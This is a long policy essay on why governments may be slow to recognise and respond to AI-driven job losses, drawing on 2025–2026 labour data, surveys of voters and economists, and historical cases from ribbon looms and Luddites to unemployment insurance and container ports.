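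The payroll survey would not confirm AI job losses any sooner. According to BLS's *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*, which predates the latest revisions, the economy added an average of about 74,000 jobs a month over that year. AI losses of 30,000 a month would cut this to 44,000, which would look like an ordinary slowdown. The revision to September 2026 alone was nearly twice as large as that hypothetical monthly loss.

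After detecting the rise, economists would need more time to rule out other causes, since interest rates, immigration and energy prices also change during the year. A government that relied on the unemployment rate could therefore recognise the problem two years late even if it acted in good faith. It would have less excuse if it also had detailed payroll records. The Stanford study first documented a gap for young workers in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, when the national totals still showed little.

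### Asking employers whether AI was the reason

A government could try to shorten the delay by asking employers why they are cutting jobs. The BLS once did this for large layoffs, and automation was one of the reasons employers could give. They rarely gave it, and the programme ended in 2013 because of budget cuts.

New York State revived the idea in March 2025. The notice that employers there must file before a mass layoff now asks whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. By early 2026, no company that had filed a notice had answered yes. Those companies included Amazon, whose chief executive had told employees in June 2025 that AI would reduce its office workforce.

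Public announcements give a different impression. Of about 1.2 million US job cuts announced in 2025, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 for which employers gave AI as a reason. The two counts cover different places and layoffs, but employers' motives also differ. A company that blames AI in an official notice invites criticism from workers and politicians. In a statement to investors, blaming AI can make cuts look like progress when the real reason is weak sales. DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

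In November 2025 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, proposed a broader federal rule. Their bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor on layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled jobs that result from AI. Counting unfilled jobs would address the biggest weakness of New York's question, since most of the evidence so far concerns hiring. But employers would still decide which changes were due to AI, and even an honest manager often can't tell. If AI lets a team of ten do the work of eleven in a year when sales are flat, the firm could reasonably give either as its reason for not hiring.

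Researchers may learn more by asking firms how they use AI and then comparing their employment records, as Bergeaud and colleagues did in France. Employers have less reason to mislead when asked about software rather than blame. But firms that adopt AI early differ from those that don't, and may already have been growing faster.

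## What voters, economists and politicians believe about the cause

Voters form a view about why people are losing jobs even when the data are unclear, and governments usually act on problems that voters notice and want fixed. If voters did not see technology as a threat to jobs, or blamed something else, that would help explain why governments are slow to act.

### Worry without an agreed remedy

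Most Americans now see AI as a threat to jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Among adults under 30, whose employment has suffered most in occupations exposed to AI, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

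British opinion looks similar. *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (Powell, 2026) reports that the polling firm Public First found two-thirds of UK adults expect AI to contribute to unemployment. But the two polls asked different questions. Someone can expect AI to put people out of work for a while without expecting fewer jobs in 20 years.

In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Lack of concern among voters may help explain why governments did little then, but it can't explain inaction in 2026.

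People may worry more about the country than about themselves, which would help explain why worry has not turned into pressure for a particular policy. In a Pew survey published in 2016, two-thirds of Americans expected that within 50 years machines would do much of the work now done by humans, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. AI may have weakened that confidence since.

People also support several remedies at once. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that 57% of a public sample of 401 supported a job guarantee and 48% supported a universal basic income. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner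 surveyed 1,035 Australians for *Policy interventions for the future of work* and found that those worried about displacement favoured a broad mix of policies. A government can easily put off choosing when voters like several expensive options but don't insist on any of them.

Money may also fail to replace what people fear losing. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. It asked workers whether they would give up their job for a guaranteed income set at various percentages of their salary. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. Only 26% valued their work mainly for pay and benefits, while the rest cared more about purpose, company or status.

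These answers are hypothetical, and people might choose differently if the money were real. Jacobs also found that, among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply among those who valued work for reasons other than pay. Worry of this kind can lead people to vote against the government without demanding any programme.

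### Trade, immigration or machines

Voters who have lost jobs to machines may blame something else. Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, found that public discussion in the United States in 2018 attributed lost manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. In two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, Mutz varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. This made an important difference to how much they supported international trade, how upset they were about the losses, and whether they thought tariffs could bring the jobs back.

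In three experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the threat of automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), this information neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk.

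The two sets of experiments do not necessarily conflict. Mutz changed people's explanations for past job losses, while Zhang told people about jobs that machines might take. Someone can accept that robots will replace workers in future and still blame imports for the factory that closed ten years ago. If voters reason this way, general warnings about AI will change their demands less than clear evidence about why particular jobs disappeared. Official statistics rarely provide that evidence.

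The 2016 election survey also contains signs of misplaced blame. Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose new trade agreements. Compared with someone in the safest kind of job, someone in the riskiest had about 1.5 times the odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration and 1.4 times the odds on trade, after allowing for education, age, party and other differences. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero. But the pattern also held among people such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs are hardly threatened by imports.

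This does not prove that voters were confused. Imports did cost some American factory jobs, and workers in risky occupations may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, propose that voters who want their country to be self-sufficient hesitate to restrict automation because doing so could weaken its strongest industries, a drawback they do not see in limiting imports. On this account, a voter can know that automation eliminated the jobs and still prefer a tariff.

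Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, put more weight on identity. They argue that moving jobs abroad angers people because foreigners visibly gain from it, whereas automation benefits no obvious group of outsiders.

Both arguments suggest that AI could be more divisive outside the United States than earlier automation was. If a country buys its AI from American companies, its voters can blame foreigners, and its government can restrict those companies with less harm to its own industries. However, this is an inference from research on factory work, and people also oppose AI locally. Garekar reports that residents near Philadelphia have put up signs against data centres.

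In newer experiments, Magistro and Lee-Whiting gave people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States information about the costs and benefits of automation. The information affected whether people thought a firm's decision to automate was fair, but their policy preferences changed relatively little. A sense of unfairness could still make automation a bigger issue at elections, even if voters' policy preferences stay the same.

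People may want more protection even if they are not afraid. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain were asked to use generative AI. Those who did felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policy. In *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?*, Fan, Ning and He (2024) describe the research on automation risk and policy preferences as mixed and even contradictory. That body of research does not support the claim that governments are slow only because voters blame foreigners.

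### What economists expect

Economists are much less sure than the public that AI will lead to job losses. In May 2026 the Clark Center asked prominent US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports that 9% agreed, 25% disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain, with each answer weighted by the economist's confidence.

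The same panel worried more about pay than about unemployment. About half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and only 13% disagreed. In a comment published by the Clark Center, Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would. A government watching only unemployment could therefore miss the harm these economists think more likely.

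Over a shorter period, economists lean towards expecting a small loss of jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site, surveyed up to 120 economists and other experts in July 2026. Of those who answered the question, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment over the next year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. The panel forecast only a small rise in unemployment, from 4.2% at the time of the survey to about 4.4% at the end of 2026.

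The most detailed forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), who wrote the full study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 people with excellent forecasting records, as well as the public sample. Respondents first gave overall forecasts for the US economy, then forecasts for scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

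Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows their median forecasts under that scenario for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Year | Participation with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 62.6% |
| 2030 | 59.1% |
| 2050 | 55.0% |

They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Yet they expected unemployment of only 6% in this scenario, below its level in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the damage would come from people leaving the labour force.

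The economists' forecasts stayed much closer to past trends when they did not assume a particular scenario. Many reasoned that businesses take years to adopt new technology and that shortages of power and chips would slow adoption further. But the respondents answered before companies released the more capable models of 2026, so some might now put the chance of rapid progress well above 14%.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Governments therefore can't count on technical progress to settle the argument, because economists who agree about what AI can do may still expect very different effects on employment.

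### The July 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a call for urgent preparation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek, Tom Cunningham and Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the Stanford payroll study. Korinek argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

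The statement is four sentences long. It says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*. Poets&Quants' *Dozens of B-School Profs Warn 'We Must Act Now'* (2026) notes that the statement recommends no policies.

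A signed letter is weak evidence about what will happen. Only people who agree with it sign, so 200 signatures do not show what share of economists agree. The Clark Center's poll is a better measure of that share because it put the same question to a fixed panel and counted the doubters. The letter is also worded cautiously enough that people with very different forecasts could sign it. Daron Acemoglu did, although in May he had called the evidence that AI would affect high-skilled workers "scant" outside coding.

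Some signatories also have a stake in the subject. BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) lists OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic among them, and Korinek is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. AI companies benefit when people believe their products will transform the economy, but warnings about job losses also invite taxes and regulation, so it is unclear whether such warnings help the companies overall.

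The letter is better evidence that many experts think governments should prepare before the facts are clear. An economist who puts the chance of mass job loss at one in ten could still sign it, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports that most economists still saw little disruption in April 2026, but had begun to take the possibility seriously and worried that policymakers were not ready.

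### Why politicians may wait

Politicians' beliefs are harder to measure than voters', because what ministers say in public is not necessarily what they think. One forecast suggests, however, that public opinion is not the main obstacle to policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72% of economists supported a retraining programme for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, and the public also favoured this kind of targeted help. The economists expected the programme to add about 2.8 million people to the labour force by 2030 if AI progress was rapid, but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

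Governments may be slow to recognise technological unemployment partly because they rely on AI for growth. Powell, of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, notes that UK ministers want the country to adopt AI faster than any other G7 member. Ministers who are urging firms to use AI have a reason not to dwell on the jobs it may replace. Sectors vulnerable to AI, such as finance, also bring in much of Britain's tax revenue, so the government could lose income just as more people needed support.

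Garekar attributes the US government's hesitation partly to how spread out the job losses are. A factory closure devastates one town and gives its representatives a cause, whereas a few unfilled office jobs in every city do neither. Technology companies are also major political donors, and unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce. This account is plausible, but it does not show that donations changed any decision. AI companies also do not always oppose redistribution. Powell notes that OpenAI has published proposals that include robot taxes and a national wealth fund.

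Acting early is also politically risky. If a government raises taxes to prepare for job losses that never come, voters will remember the taxes, and opponents can cite the false alarms of the 1930s and 1960s. If the losses do come, voters may never notice the harm that preparation prevented. A government that waits can at least say that experts disagreed. Powell's own institute has published scenarios for Britain that range from no jobs lost to eight million.

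### When waiting is reasonable

Waiting can also be the right decision for the public. A large programme may turn out to be unnecessary or badly designed, and the best policy depends on how quickly AI spreads. Waiting a year before starting such a programme makes sense if:

- *q* × (1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance of a wave of lasting job loss, *q* is the chance that another year of evidence will settle the question, *C* is the money wasted if the programme proves unnecessary, and *D* is the extra harm from a year's delay if the wave comes. The left-hand side is the expected saving from waiting, and the right-hand side is the expected harm.

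Suppose *p* is 14%, borrowing the economists' figure for rapid AI progress, *C* is $10 billion and *D* is $20 billion. If there is an even chance that a year's evidence will settle the question, waiting saves an expected $4.3 billion and costs $2.8 billion, so the government should wait. If the chance is one in four, the expected saving drops to about $2.2 billion and the government should act now.

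National unemployment figures could take about two years to reveal even a substantial loss of jobs. A government that relies on them will probably know little more after a year, which makes waiting hard to defend. It has a better case for waiting if it uses the time to collect detailed payroll records and study how firms use AI.

Uncertainty about AI is a much weaker argument against cheap preparation than against a large new entitlement. A permanent basic income would be expensive to introduce and hard to withdraw, which raises *C*. Designing a retraining scheme without yet funding it might cost $500 million. Even with a 50% chance of learning more within a year, that would be worth doing now if it prevented more than about $1.5 billion of harm from delay.

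A politician can weigh the cost of waiting differently from the public. If a minister expects half the harm from delay to come after the next election and ignores that half, the perceived cost of waiting falls from $2.8 billion to $1.4 billion. The minister then waits even with only a one-in-four chance of learning anything decisive.

Governments should also use the same assumptions about AI in all their plans. British ministers have called AI an "industrial revolution in a decade". Rapid progress need not cause lasting unemployment, but a treasury that counts on it for growth cannot reasonably dismiss that progress as too unlikely to prepare for in its employment plans.

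## How countries responded differently to earlier technologies

A minister who worries about job displacement also has to consider what other countries will do. Ricardo warned that if a state discouraged machinery, owners would move their capital abroad. Governments have often treated the same technology differently, so we can check how often production moved, which workers lost out when it did, and what ended the differences in policy.

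### The ribbon loom

The ribbon loom let one person weave up to sixteen silk ribbons at once instead of one. In the 1600s many European authorities restricted it because they feared for the weavers' livelihoods. Leiden's council banned it after weavers rioted, Cologne banned it in 1676, and Hamburg's senate ordered it burned in public. The Dutch authorities eventually allowed the loom under certain conditions but forbade its export.

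In 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled a ribbon loom from Haarlem to Basel. According to Burghartz, in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, he persuaded the city council to allow it, and 22 of the new looms were running by 1670. The guild weavers protested that year because they feared the competition and feared that German states would shut out all Basel ribbons as inferior goods. The merchants who owned the looms offered to pay a new export tax, which helped win over the council.

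Topkaya, Hochreiter and Heiniger, in *Produzieren und Finanzieren*, describe the outcome as a compromise, because the council banned the loom inside the city walls but not in the surrounding countryside. Merchants had villagers do the weaving at lower cost. The ban therefore did not protect the guild weavers from competition, and relations between town and country weavers stayed tense into the 19th century.

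Basel gained an advantage over Krefeld, Lyon and Saint-Étienne, where the authorities had banned the loom, and by the 1680s it led the German market. In 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned the sale of ribbons made on such looms, and in 1719 the braid makers of Augsburg got the ban renewed. A sales ban was potentially much more dangerous to Basel than a production ban, because the city lay outside the Empire but many of its customers lived inside it. Basel's merchants warned that several thousand people would starve. Diplomacy in Vienna achieved little, but the city reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that kept the trade fair there open to its merchants. Although the Emperor's ban covered the whole market, Frankfurt's exception was enough to keep the trade going.

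Competition eventually ended the production bans too. In 1749 Prussia allowed its ribbon makers to use the loom, on the grounds that much cheaper Swiss and Dutch ribbons were selling widely there. Saxony followed in 1765. Basel had nearly 2,300 ribbon looms by the 1780s.

Basel had other advantages besides the loom. Protestant refugees had brought capital and trading contacts, and village labour was cheap. Krefeld also became a leading ribbon centre, so its ban did no permanent damage. Basel also kept a restriction of its own, under which the silk dyers' guild shut merchants out of dyeing. Merchants complained that local dyers could not produce fashionable colours, and sent yarn to Zurich, Bern, Italy and Holland instead, but the council sided with the dyers in 1745. According to Burghartz, the dyers then adapted to the ribbon makers' needs, and no further complaints are known from the rest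 of the century.

### Machine-breakers in Britain and France

Britain made destroying machinery punishable by death in 1769, and Frey argues in MIT Sloan Management Review that its governments were the first to side with innovators instead of rioters. They were less consistent in practice, as Horn (2005) finds in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* that protest and intimidation often won concessions from local officials in the 18th century.

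The government became much harsher after 1811, when the Luddites began smashing textile machinery. In the Midlands they destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 knitting frames. The government deployed 12,000 troops against them in 1812, more than the Duke of Wellington had when he began his campaign in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Courts hanged more than 30 Luddites in 1812 and 1813. In 1830 farm workers broke threshing machines across southern England in the Swing riots, and the courts hanged nine people for machine-breaking and sent more than 200 to Australia. By Horn's count, the Luddites and the Swing rioters together killed two people.

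France's largest wave of machine-breaking came in 1789, at the start of the Revolution. Horn argues that fear of another uprising discouraged French manufacturers from installing machines, whereas the British government faced no comparable threat and could use force freely. But French workers did not gain lasting protection. In 1791 the revolutionary government abolished the guilds and banned workers' associations.

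Low wages are a rival explanation for the slow spread of machines in France. Around 1790 Britain had about 20,000 spinning jennies and France had about 900. The historian Robert Allen calculated that buying a jenny was very profitable in England but barely worthwhile in France, where labour was cheaper. French manufacturers might therefore have bought few jennies even if nobody had threatened to break them.

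French spinners could also lose work to machines in Britain. A treaty of 1786 cut French duties on British cottons, which sold widely in France just before the Revolution. Breaking spinning jennies in Normandy did not stop competition from those in Lancashire. Britain and France went to war in 1793, and French manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning over the next twenty years while the government kept British cottons out. *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review of Horn's later book, summarises his view that state intervention put France on a different path of industrialisation, and that the Revolution helped its economy overall.

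Resistance delayed machines for longer in China. Craft guilds opposed a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in 1876 so fiercely that local officials refused to support it. Over the following decades, Chinese hand spinners lost much of their market to yarn from mills in India and Japan.

Governments had choices other than hanging protesters or keeping machines out. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, argues that most English protesters objected to what machinery did to workers, not to innovation itself. In 1779 a crowd near Blackburn destroyed every carding engine and other machines driven by water or horses, but it targeted only jennies with more than 24 spindles, which suggests that it would have tolerated smaller ones. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, point out that Britain's poor law, which was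 designed for bad harvests, ended up paying relief to some of the people whom machines had displaced.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain also tried to stop other countries from copying its machines. A 1718 law banned recruiting skilled workers to go abroad. Later laws, most of them passed between 1774 and 1786, banned exports of textile machinery and of equipment for metalworking, papermaking, glass, pottery and leather. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found that these rules became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

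Technology moved between countries most easily through the people who knew how to use it. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester, spent decades recruiting English workers for the French government, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. About 1,000 British engineers and artisans crossed the Channel during the 18th century. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States having memorised the designs, and soon built the first successful water-powered spinning mill there. When a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his tools, customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England. He replied with a line of verse, "He that imposes an oath makes it", which made them laugh.

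Machines were bulkier, but smugglers still loaded them at major ports. Drawing on Jeremy's research, the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* recounts that smugglers could buy insurance against seizure. For a foreign buyer, the ban worked like a tax equal to the smuggler's fee plus the insurance premium. The post contrasts this with modern US export controls, which many foreign firms obey because they fear American penalties.

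Britain's Parliament lifted the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines. A mechanic could now legally go to France and build a machine that his employer could not ship there. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license some exports, so officials had to decide case by case which machines were harmless. Machine makers wanted the export ban lifted because they were losing orders, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep it because it held back their competitors. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

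The bans may have slowed the spread of British methods, but it is hard to say by how much. Jeremy concludes in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that when and how Philadelphia's manufacturers acquired the new technology depended on markets and technical limits as well as on efforts to help or hinder the transfer. Repealing the bans caused no obvious loss of work in Britain, where employment in cotton factories kept growing through the 1850s even as other countries bought British machines.

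Trade barriers sometimes moved British jobs abroad more effectively than foreign recruiters did. Thousands of lace workers from the English East Midlands moved to northern France, many of them on their own initiative. From Calais they could sell to customers on the Continent without paying French duties or smugglers.

### Unemployment insurance, 1905 to 1935

Unemployment insurance helps workers displaced by machines without testing why they lost their jobs. The dates of the first national laws show that industrial countries can adopt much the same idea at very different times.

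| Year of law | Country | Type of scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | France | Subsidies to voluntary funds |
| 1906 | Norway | Subsidies to voluntary funds |
| 1907 | Denmark | Subsidies to voluntary funds |
| 1911 | United Kingdom | Compulsory in selected industries |
| 1919 | Italy | Compulsory |
| 1927 | Germany | Compulsory |
| 1934 | Sweden | Subsidies to voluntary funds |
| 1935 | United States | Federal tax that pushed states to set up compulsory schemes |

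The countries did not act in order of need. British unemployment was only about 3% when Parliament passed the 1911 law, although memories of a recession in 1908 and 1909 were fresh. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, but Congress did not act until 1935. Most states paid their first benefits in 1938 or later, so the response lag alone was about three years.

Introducing unemployment insurance early cost British employers little. They paid two and a half pence a week per insured worker, or about 0.7% of a wage of 30 shillings. Britain had high unemployment throughout the 1920s, probably more because of weak exports and an overvalued pound than because of generous benefits, which some economists have blamed. Nobody has shown that shipyards or engineering works left Britain because of the insurance.

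American states were more afraid of acting alone, because a factory could move from Ohio to Indiana and keep the same customers without paying any customs duty. Wisconsin was the only state to pass a law before 1935. The Social Security Act of that year dealt with the problem through a federal payroll tax, which reached 3% in 1938. Employers could subtract what they paid into an approved state scheme, up to 90% of the tax:

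- payroll of $100,000 in a state with a scheme: up to $2,700 to the state scheme and $300 to the federal government
- payroll of $100,000 in a state without a scheme: $3,000 to the federal government

A state that refused to insure its workers could no longer offer employers lower costs, and would only lose the money. Every state had passed an unemployment insurance law by the middle of 1937. When the Supreme Court upheld the tax that year, Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that many states had held back for fear of putting their industries at a disadvantage. The scheme needed a federal government that could tax employers in every state, and independent countries have no such government above them.

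### Matches and working hours

Countries have sometimes coordinated labour standards by treaty. The best early example concerns white phosphorus, a poison that made matches cheap and easy to strike. Its fumes destroyed the jawbones of people who worked with it. Finland banned it in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. Switzerland banned it in 1879 but lifted the ban three years later, because the substitutes worked badly and people made and sold phosphorus matches illegally.

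In 1898 two French chemists patented matches made with a much safer compound than white phosphorus. Seven European countries signed a treaty in Berne in 1906 against making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. The import ban stopped factories outside the treaty from undercutting factories inside it. Britain passed its own ban in 1908 and joined the treaty. In the United States, the Diamond Match Company gave up its patent on the safe compound, and in 1912 Congress placed a prohibitive tax on white phosphorus matches because it doubted it had the power to ban them.

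The treaty on white phosphorus matches worked under unusually good conditions. Manufacturers had an affordable substitute and could protect workers without employing more people. Inspectors could also test a match for the chemical, but no similar test of an imported insurance policy or piece of cloth would show how many workers a machine had replaced.

The founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO) built on this experience in 1919. They wrote in the preamble to its constitution that a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs. They reasoned that a country with long hours can sell more cheaply, so its competitors hesitate to shorten their own. The ILO's first convention limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week.

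Several large countries then waited for one another. France ratified the convention in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany did so too, and Italy had also made its ratification conditional, although Belgium had ratified without conditions in 1926. Britain never ratified. Its governments objected that the convention conflicted with existing union overtime agreements, especially on the railways. Germany and France had already introduced an eight-hour day under national law despite fear of competition, but that fear made countries reluctant to promise never to lengthen hours again, and Germany allowed widespread exceptions from 1923.

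During the Depression, unions argued that shorter hours would spread the available work among more people. The ILO adopted a convention on the 40-hour week in 1935, citing mass unemployment and the wish that workers share in the benefits of technical progress. The convention needed only two ratifications to take effect. New Zealand ratified it in 1938, but no second country did so until 1956.

### France's 40-hour week

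France acted alone in June 1936. Léon Blum's government cut the normal week from 48 to 40 hours without reducing weekly pay, just after employers had agreed to raise wages by 7% to 15%. The shorter week by itself raised hourly pay by 20%, and with the wage increases the total rise was between 28% and 38%.

The government devalued the franc that autumn, which made French goods cheaper abroad, but rising prices soon offset much of the benefit. Industrial output stagnated and unemployment fell only modestly. In November 1938 a new finance minister, Paul Reynaud, made longer hours much easier and cheaper for employers. Output then rose quickly, although rearmament and the return of capital from abroad also helped.

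Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland compared French industries, which switched to the shorter week at different times, and concluded that the law reduced output. A shortage of skilled workers may have mattered more than foreign competition. Many unemployed people lacked the skills factories needed, so a firm that lost eight hours of a skilled machinist's week often could not hire someone to cover those hours. France might have had much the same problem if Germany and Britain had adopted the 40-hour week too. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden, uniform cut in hours than against acting alone.

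### Containers and dockworkers

Before containers, gangs of dockers loaded ships by hand, one crate or sack at a time. In 1956, loading loose cargo on a medium-sized ship cost nearly $6 a ton, while the American haulier Malcom McLean calculated that loading his first container ship cost about 16 cents a ton. Savings that large gave shipping companies a strong reason to avoid any port that refused containers, and left plenty of money to compensate dockers.

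In 1960, the longshoremen's union and employers on the US West Coast agreed to share the savings from new working methods. Employers could bring in machinery and drop work rules that required unnecessary men or double handling of cargo. In return, they paid about $29 million over five and a half years for earlier retirement, lump sums for long-serving men and a guarantee of minimum weekly earnings. The agreement also barred them from laying off fully registered dockers because of the new methods. Trade grew so fast that employers did not have to pay out the earnings guarantee during the first agreement.

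The agreement covered the whole coast, so a shipping company could not escape it by moving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. But it gave much less to casual workers and partly registered men, who were the easiest to do without. It also did not settle who would pack containers away from the docks. That question contributed to a strike of more than four months in 1971 and 1972, when some cargo went through Canada and Mexico instead.

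Britain protected dockers by law, but only in some ports. Under the National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947, only registered dockers could do dock work in those ports, and employers could not dismiss them without the agreement of boards on which unions held half the seats. The government left out Felixstowe because it was too small in 1947, and the port's private owners opened a container terminal there in 1967.

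London's main container port, Tilbury, was in the scheme. Dockers refused to work its new container berths from 1968 until 1970, when the union and the employers agreed on terms. A large British shipping consortium had to start its container service to Australia through ports on the Continent. Felixstowe meanwhile took on new traffic. It later became Britain's largest container port and now handles more than a third of the country's container trade.

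Companies also avoided the scheme by packing and unpacking containers at inland depots, where they could hire other workers for less than a registered docker's pay. Dockers picketed the depots in 1972, and in July a court jailed five of them for defying its orders. The threat of a general strike helped free them within days, but about 40,000 dockers went on strike anyway. The settlement gave larger payments to men who left the industry and something close to a job for life to those who stayed. It did not bring the depots or Felixstowe into the scheme.

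The number of registered dockers had fallen to about 9,400 by 1989, when the government abolished the scheme. Containers would have eliminated most of these jobs under any rules, but the gap in the scheme's coverage affected where the remaining work went. Geography also mattered, because Felixstowe is close to the main shipping routes and had room for large terminals, while the old London docks were cramped and too far upriver for big ships. Southampton became a major container port despite being in the scheme. Felixstowe's dockers belonged to the same union as London's, so shipping companies were not simply escaping organised labour.

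Both bargains protected existing dockers, but the American one left employers fewer places where they could avoid it. The British government could have extended its scheme to every port and inland depot in the country, though this would still not have covered foreign ports such as Rotterdam and Antwerp. A Labour government tried to widen the scheme in 1976, but Parliament weakened the proposal.

### Aid for displaced workers in the United States and Europe

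Governments can also help people who lose their jobs without intervening in production. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, and the European Union set up its Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006. Both began as compensation for job losses caused by trade, but the European fund now also covers those caused by automation.

| | US Trade Adjustment Assistance | EU fund, under rules since 2021 |
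|---|---|---|
| Cause of job loss | Foreign trade | Any major restructuring, including automation |
| Usual minimum | Three workers | 200 workers |
| Who can apply | Workers, unions, employers or state agencies | National governments |
| Main help | Training and extended income support | Training, job-search help and business start-up grants |

The American programme shows how much requiring workers to prove why they lost their jobs can delay help. At first, workers had to prove that a cut in tariffs was the main reason for rising imports, and that those imports were the main reason for their job losses. The government approved no groups of workers until 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974, but people who lost jobs to machines still did not qualify unless trade was also involved. The programme stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, after Congress failed to renew it.

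The EU's Globalisation Adjustment Fund also covered only job losses caused by trade at first. It added those caused by the financial crisis in 2009, and in 2021 it dropped the need to identify a particular cause. An official no longer has to decide whether a bank cut 300 jobs because of software, foreign competition or bad management. This removes most of the recognition lag for the people the fund covers, but not the response lag, because a government must apply for each payment and EU institutions must approve it. The fund is also small. EU governments cut its annual limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, in a 2024 budget revision.

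Neither fund is well suited to the effects of AI suggested by early evidence. A company that hires 200 fewer graduates makes nobody redundant, so there are no displaced workers for whom to seek funding.

It is also unclear how much such programmes help. An official evaluation published in 2012 found that participants in the American programme earned less four years after losing their jobs than similar workers who had not taken part. Some government investigators approve more applications than others, so approval is partly a matter of luck. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this variation to estimate the programme's effect, and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years. His comparison is more convincing than the official one, which may be skewed because workers who choose long retraining may have had worse prospects to begin with. But his result applies mainly to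 borderline applicants, on whom investigators could disagree.

### How much famous cases can prove

Production was most likely to move when a firm could leave the restricted area and still reach the same customers, as firms could from Basel's villages and Felixstowe. The Berne treaty prevented this by covering imports, and the American payroll tax did so by charging employers in every state. Firms had no strong reason to move when a policy cost them little, as with British unemployment insurance.

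These cases cannot show how often separate national policies cause production to move, because historians are more likely to write about the cases where it did. Suppose policy differences between countries cause production to move in ten cases out of 100. If historians describe nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, production will have moved in half of the cases they describe, five times the true rate.

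A single case also cannot show which of several causes produced an outcome. Basel differed from Lyon in its refugees and its access to rural labour as well as its rules, and Germany differs from the United States in much more than how it treats workers displaced by robots. Only the French hours law and Hyman's study of trade assistance allow a nearly fair comparison, because in both, similar industries or workers came under different rules for reasons largely unrelated to their prospects.

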